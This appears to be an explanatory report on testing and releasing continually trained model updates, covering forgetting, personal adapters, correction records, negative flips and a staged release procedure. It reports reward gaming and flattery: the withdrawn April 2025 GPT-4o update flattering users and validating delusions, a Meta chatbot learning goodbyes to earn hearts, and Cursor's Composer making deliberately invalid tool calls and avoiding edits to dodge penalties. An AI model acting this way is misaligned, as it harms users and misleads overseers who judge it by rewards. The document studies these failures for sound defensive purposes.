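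| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4 | 52.2 | 43.8 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5 | 53.7 | 57.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 59.1 |

Gemma ended up worse than it started, while Qwen kept nearly all its gains. Forgetting explains only part of the decline, because training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. As with Kongsilp's nightly-trained models, training on a harmful update can do as much damage as forgetting a useful one.

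Paula and colleagues also measured how far each version's next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's on a fixed set of questions. Versions that had moved further tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 in the original task order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. This is another reason to treat the size of a change as only a rough guide to harm.

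### When a user's own tastes change

Keeping every old preference would also be a mistake, because people change. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, update each user's personal adapter on only some of that user's new writing. They score each new example by

$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapted}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}$$

Here $p_{\text{adapted}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the average per-token probabilities the model gives the user's text with and without the personal adapter. The first term favours text that the adapter hasn't learned to predict, and the second excludes gibberish. With $\alpha = 1$, text scores −0.2 if its average probability is 0.05 with the adapter and 0.2 without it. Text that the adapter already predicts well, with a probability of 0.4 with the adapter and 0.2 without it, scores −2.3.

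The adapter trains on the top-scoring 30%. SPRInG also saves up to 50 examples that remain hard to predict and looks up relevant ones when it writes for that user. Kim and Kim tested it on researchers' abstracts and customers' product reviews, with 100 users for each task and each user's history split into five periods. They scored the generated text's word overlap with the user's real text from 0 to 100.

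On abstracts, an adapter trained on all the data scored 30.0, one trained on a random 30% scored 31.2, and one trained on the top 30% scored 32.4, so half of the improvement came from training on less data. On reviews, choosing data by score beat random selection by only 0.1 points.

For abstracts, the selective adapter also did worse than EWC (33.1) and the best replay method (33.7). The complete system beat both with 35.0, but only because it also looked up saved examples. This suggests developers shouldn't rely on an adapter alone to preserve a user's history.

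The score can also reject a real change. If a user adopts a style to which the base model assigns very low probabilities (0.005 and 0.02), the new text scores −2.5, lower than the text the adapter had already learned. Kim and Kim also acknowledge the opposite error, mistaking a temporary change of topic for a lasting change of taste.

Replacing the base model can undo personal learning all at once. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people's film tags on models small enough for a phone. Moving to a new generation of Qwen without the personal adapters lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points. When an update kept the same architecture, the old adapters still loaded, but 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. *Heirloom* uses the old personal model to label the user's stored inputs, then trains a new adapter to match those labels. This roughly preserved accuracy without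 the phone keeping the user's original tags. For the larger Qwen model, the process took 38 minutes and used 20% of a phone's battery.

### A record for every accepted correction

No defence guarantees that a particular correction will survive, so the developer should keep a record of each one and rerun its tests after every merge. The earlier question about boiling water could have this entry:

| Part of the record | Example |
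|---|---|
| Correction | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because of lower air pressure, not weaker gravity |
| Source | One user's reply, with the date and the textbook that confirms it |
| Scope | Everyone |
| Tests that must pass | The original question and two rewordings |
| Test that must not change | Why a person weighs very slightly less on a mountain (gravity is the right answer here) |

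The rewordings check that the model has learned more than the original wording, and the last test catches the kind of damage to related facts that CollabEdit's edits caused. If the developer uses the original question for replay, the rewordings should stay out of the training data, or the model may memorise the test. A test for a preference can use the requesting user's adapter or memory and check a property of the answer, such as its length.

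A correction's source and scope matter most when it contradicts an older one. A developer who knows them can spot the conflict before merging, then check the facts or find that the two corrections belong to different users and should stay separate. Otherwise, the newer correction replaces the older one by default. Some entries also need an expiry date, because answers to questions such as who is president change.

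In federated learning, a phone can keep its owner's tests and report only whether they passed. Phones that are rarely online will often miss the check, and the developer should count their owners' corrections as untested rather than passed. Reporting results separately for people who rarely give feedback also helps, because they are the least likely to complain when an old mistake returns.

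## Testing and releasing a merged update

Rerunning the tests for old corrections catches failures a developer already knows about, but a merged update can also fail in ways nobody has written a test for. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into a single model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback (including the extra reward from users' ratings), memory and newer data, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

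OpenAI tested the combined model on maths, coding, conversation and safety, and experts tried it out. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small random group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

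The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

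OpenAI is less sure of the cause than of the events themselves. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together may have made the model more flattering. It believes they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

A merged update can fail a test that each of its changes passed, even if the changes don't interact. Suppose a developer blocks any update that raises a flattery score by more than 10 points. Three changes that each add 4 points would pass individually, but the merged update would add 12 points and be blocked.

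Some people harmed by the update probably liked its answers, so their ratings would have hidden the harm, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment with easily pleased users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all the troubling conversations. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

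### Higher rewards from worse answers

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users to measure the effect of giving users' approval more weight in training.

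| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The measure contains almost no information about the other replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers to questions about tax forms could have become worse without affecting the number of hearts.

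A reward model can also become less reliable as a test once the developer has trained against it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's model for chatting with invented characters. Before the release of version 12, the team's reward model scored its replies to users' prompts higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, far above the usual range. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. Engagement per active user then fell by 2.9% in a seven-day A/B test. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

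Engagement per active user can rise simply because light users have left. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each and another 50 send two each, an average of 11. If half of the light users stop using the product, the average among those who remain rises to 14. Nie and colleagues therefore also report a measure that includes inactive users. Neither measure shows whether the conversations were good for people.

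### A new model every five hours

Cursor, which retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, has far less time for testing because each cycle lasts five hours. A cycle uses billions of tokens from people's work with the model. Before releasing a new version, Cursor tests it for significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues report a 10.3% reduction in waiting time, in addition to the gains in kept edits and user satisfaction described earlier.

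Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

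Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than when they are simulated. That is plausible for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but less so for flattery, which many people enjoy.

Extra questions might suit a cautious programmer but irritate someone in a hurry, and Cursor's company-wide averages wouldn't show the difference. Frequent releases also make slow harms hard to trace, because Cursor could release about 34 versions during a seven-day test like Meta's.

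An earlier Cursor system shows how an average improvement can depend on using one setting for everyone. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores −0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to reject. But someone who is willing to reject nine suggestions to get one good one may now miss some they would have used.

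### Less typing, lower-ranked choices

Hartmann, Suh and colleagues (2019) found in *Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions* that two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions. Firefox's address bar suggests pages from people's history and bookmarks as they type. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had chosen the ranking formula's weights by hand, and the researchers used federated learning to tune them on people's actual choices.

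The researchers planned to enrol a quarter of the users of Firefox Beta, the browser's test version. Sixty percent of these users received the new ranking, which changed every 30 minutes during training, and the rest formed two control groups. Because people were using the model while it learned, training started from the old weights and could change them only slightly in each round. The researchers also required recent visits to count for more than old ones.

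After 137 rounds, the researchers stopped training and compared the groups for ten days. People with the new ranking typed an average of 3.67 characters before choosing a suggestion, compared with 4.26 in the main control group. But the suggestions they chose were slightly further down the list, with an average position of 0.374 instead of 0.354. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

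Hartmann and colleagues concluded that it wasn't clear whether people were better off. People may have seen the right page sooner and picked it from lower down instead of typing more. That would suit a slow typist, but someone who always presses Enter on the top result might prefer the old ranking. More data on the same two measures wouldn't settle the question, so the researchers suggested surveying users.

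### A/B tests can't count the losers

An A/B test compares two groups of people, each using only one version of the model. It can therefore measure the average effect of an update without revealing how many people the update harmed. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with the old version and 72% with the new one. The update could have made 2% of users satisfied and none dissatisfied, or it could have made 30% satisfied and 28% dissatisfied.

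A developer can run a sample of each user's past requests through both the old and new models and score the answers. The paired results can then be used to estimate the share of users for whom the update makes the model worse, after allowing for noise. Replaying requests works less well for long conversations, because the user might have replied differently to the new model. The developer can also switch the same people between versions every week or two, although their experience with one version may affect how they use the other.

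### Right answers that become wrong

Paired tests also show which individual answers an update breaks. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would break about 5% of all answers and fix about as many.

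Language models have the same problem. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) describes an update that raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points but changed 2.82% of all answers from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these negative flips when the overall gain was smaller. If the same is true of frequent small merges, their modest gains could hide many newly wrong answers.

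These changes matter most when people have learned when to trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. An update halfway through raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, players did worse than they would have without it.

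For example, a player who knows exactly when the old assistant is wrong accepts the other 80% of its judgments and earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update fixes all the old errors but adds new ones on 15% of all objects, all where the player trusts the assistant. Until the player notices, they earn an average of $0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2$ cents per object.

Training can reduce negative flips. Bansal and colleagues minimise

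$$L(x) + \lambda\, C(x)\, L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the new model's loss on example $x$, $C(x)$ is 1 if the old model was right about it and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the extra penalty for breaking a right answer. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images with almost no change in accuracy. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies a constraint to preference training for the same purpose.

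The penalty can also depend on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that a user-specific penalty improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 60.5% for one group in its data but by only 3.9% for another.

New versions of language models still get many questions wrong that earlier versions got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found that moving from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions by 8.2 points, but Qwen2.5 missed 27.4% of the questions Qwen2 had answered correctly. Some of Qwen2's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since it got only a third of the questions right. On school maths problems, where guessing rarely works, Qwen2.5 missed 4.2% of the questions Qwen2 had answered correctly.

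Asking each question several times helps to separate real changes from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each of 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy was 1.6 points higher for Llama 3.1. Cacioli classified the newer model as reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it did worse in physics.

These figures are probably too high, because the method counts a change of two answers out of ten as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time. However, 71% of the questions that Cacioli classified as changed differed by four or more answers. Chance would produce a difference that large at most 12% of the time, so many of the changes are probably real.

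### A release procedure

These cases suggest the following steps:

1. Set limits before seeing any results. For example, no more than 3% of users may get a worse model beyond what noise explains, and no group chosen in advance may lose more than 2 points. Serious errors, such as encouraging someone to stop taking their medicine, need a separate limit that average gains can't offset.
2. Test each change alone, all the changes together, and the combined model with each change left out in turn.
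3. Rerun the tests of old corrections and replay users' past requests through both versions.
4. Ask experts to use the model, and let them block the release even if the numbers look good.
5. Release the update to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, while a control group keeps the old version.
6. Keep the old version ready until slow harms have had time to appear.

Leaving out one change at a time shows which one causes a failure in the combined model. For ten changes, the second step needs 22 versions, including the old model, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination. Leaving out one change at a time can still miss a problem that several changes would each cause on their own, because the problem remains when only one of them is removed.

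To meet the limit for the worst-served group, the developer needs evidence that the loss is small, and failing to find a significant loss isn't enough. If a group has ten users with 50 test questions each, and a tenth of the results change between versions, the measured change has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the developer blocks only statistically significant losses, an update that truly lowers the group's score by 2 points will pass about 71% of the time.

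A stricter rule approves the update only if the data rule out a 2-point loss with 95% confidence. A harmful update then gets through 5% of the time, but with so few questions, the rule also blocks 59% of harmless updates. With 40 users in the group, 88% of harmless updates pass. Small groups therefore need more test questions rather than looser limits.

The first users to receive an update should be a random sample. After the April failure, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to allow behaviour problems to block a release. Volunteers are useful for finding faults, but they may differ from most users. Firefox Beta, for example, had proportionally more users in Asia.

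A small trial will also usually miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test with 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including nobody affected. Among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025, the same update would seriously harm 50,000. A test with about 30,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, but so few cases would barely change the averages, so someone has to look for signs of that particular harm.

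Overlapping releases make failures harder to trace. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that three changes to Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in March and April 2026 led to six weeks of complaints, although the model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic explained that each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. One change was an instruction to keep answers short. Pre-release tests found no problem with it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, according to ice-ice-bear (2026). Developers should release changes separately where possible and record which version produced each answer.

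If an update exceeds a limit, the developer can remove the change responsible and retest the rest. When the loss comes from a real difference in preferences, the affected users could keep their old behaviour through personal parameters while everyone else gets the update.

Sheng and Lu tried sending only the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one of three tests, made no difference in another, and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. This method isn't yet a reliable substitute for withdrawing a bad update.

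To go back to an old version, the developer needs both its weights and the personal adapters that fitted it. The developer should also keep ratings of the withdrawn model out of the next round of training, because the thumbs-up that people gave to flattering answers could make the next model flatter users too.
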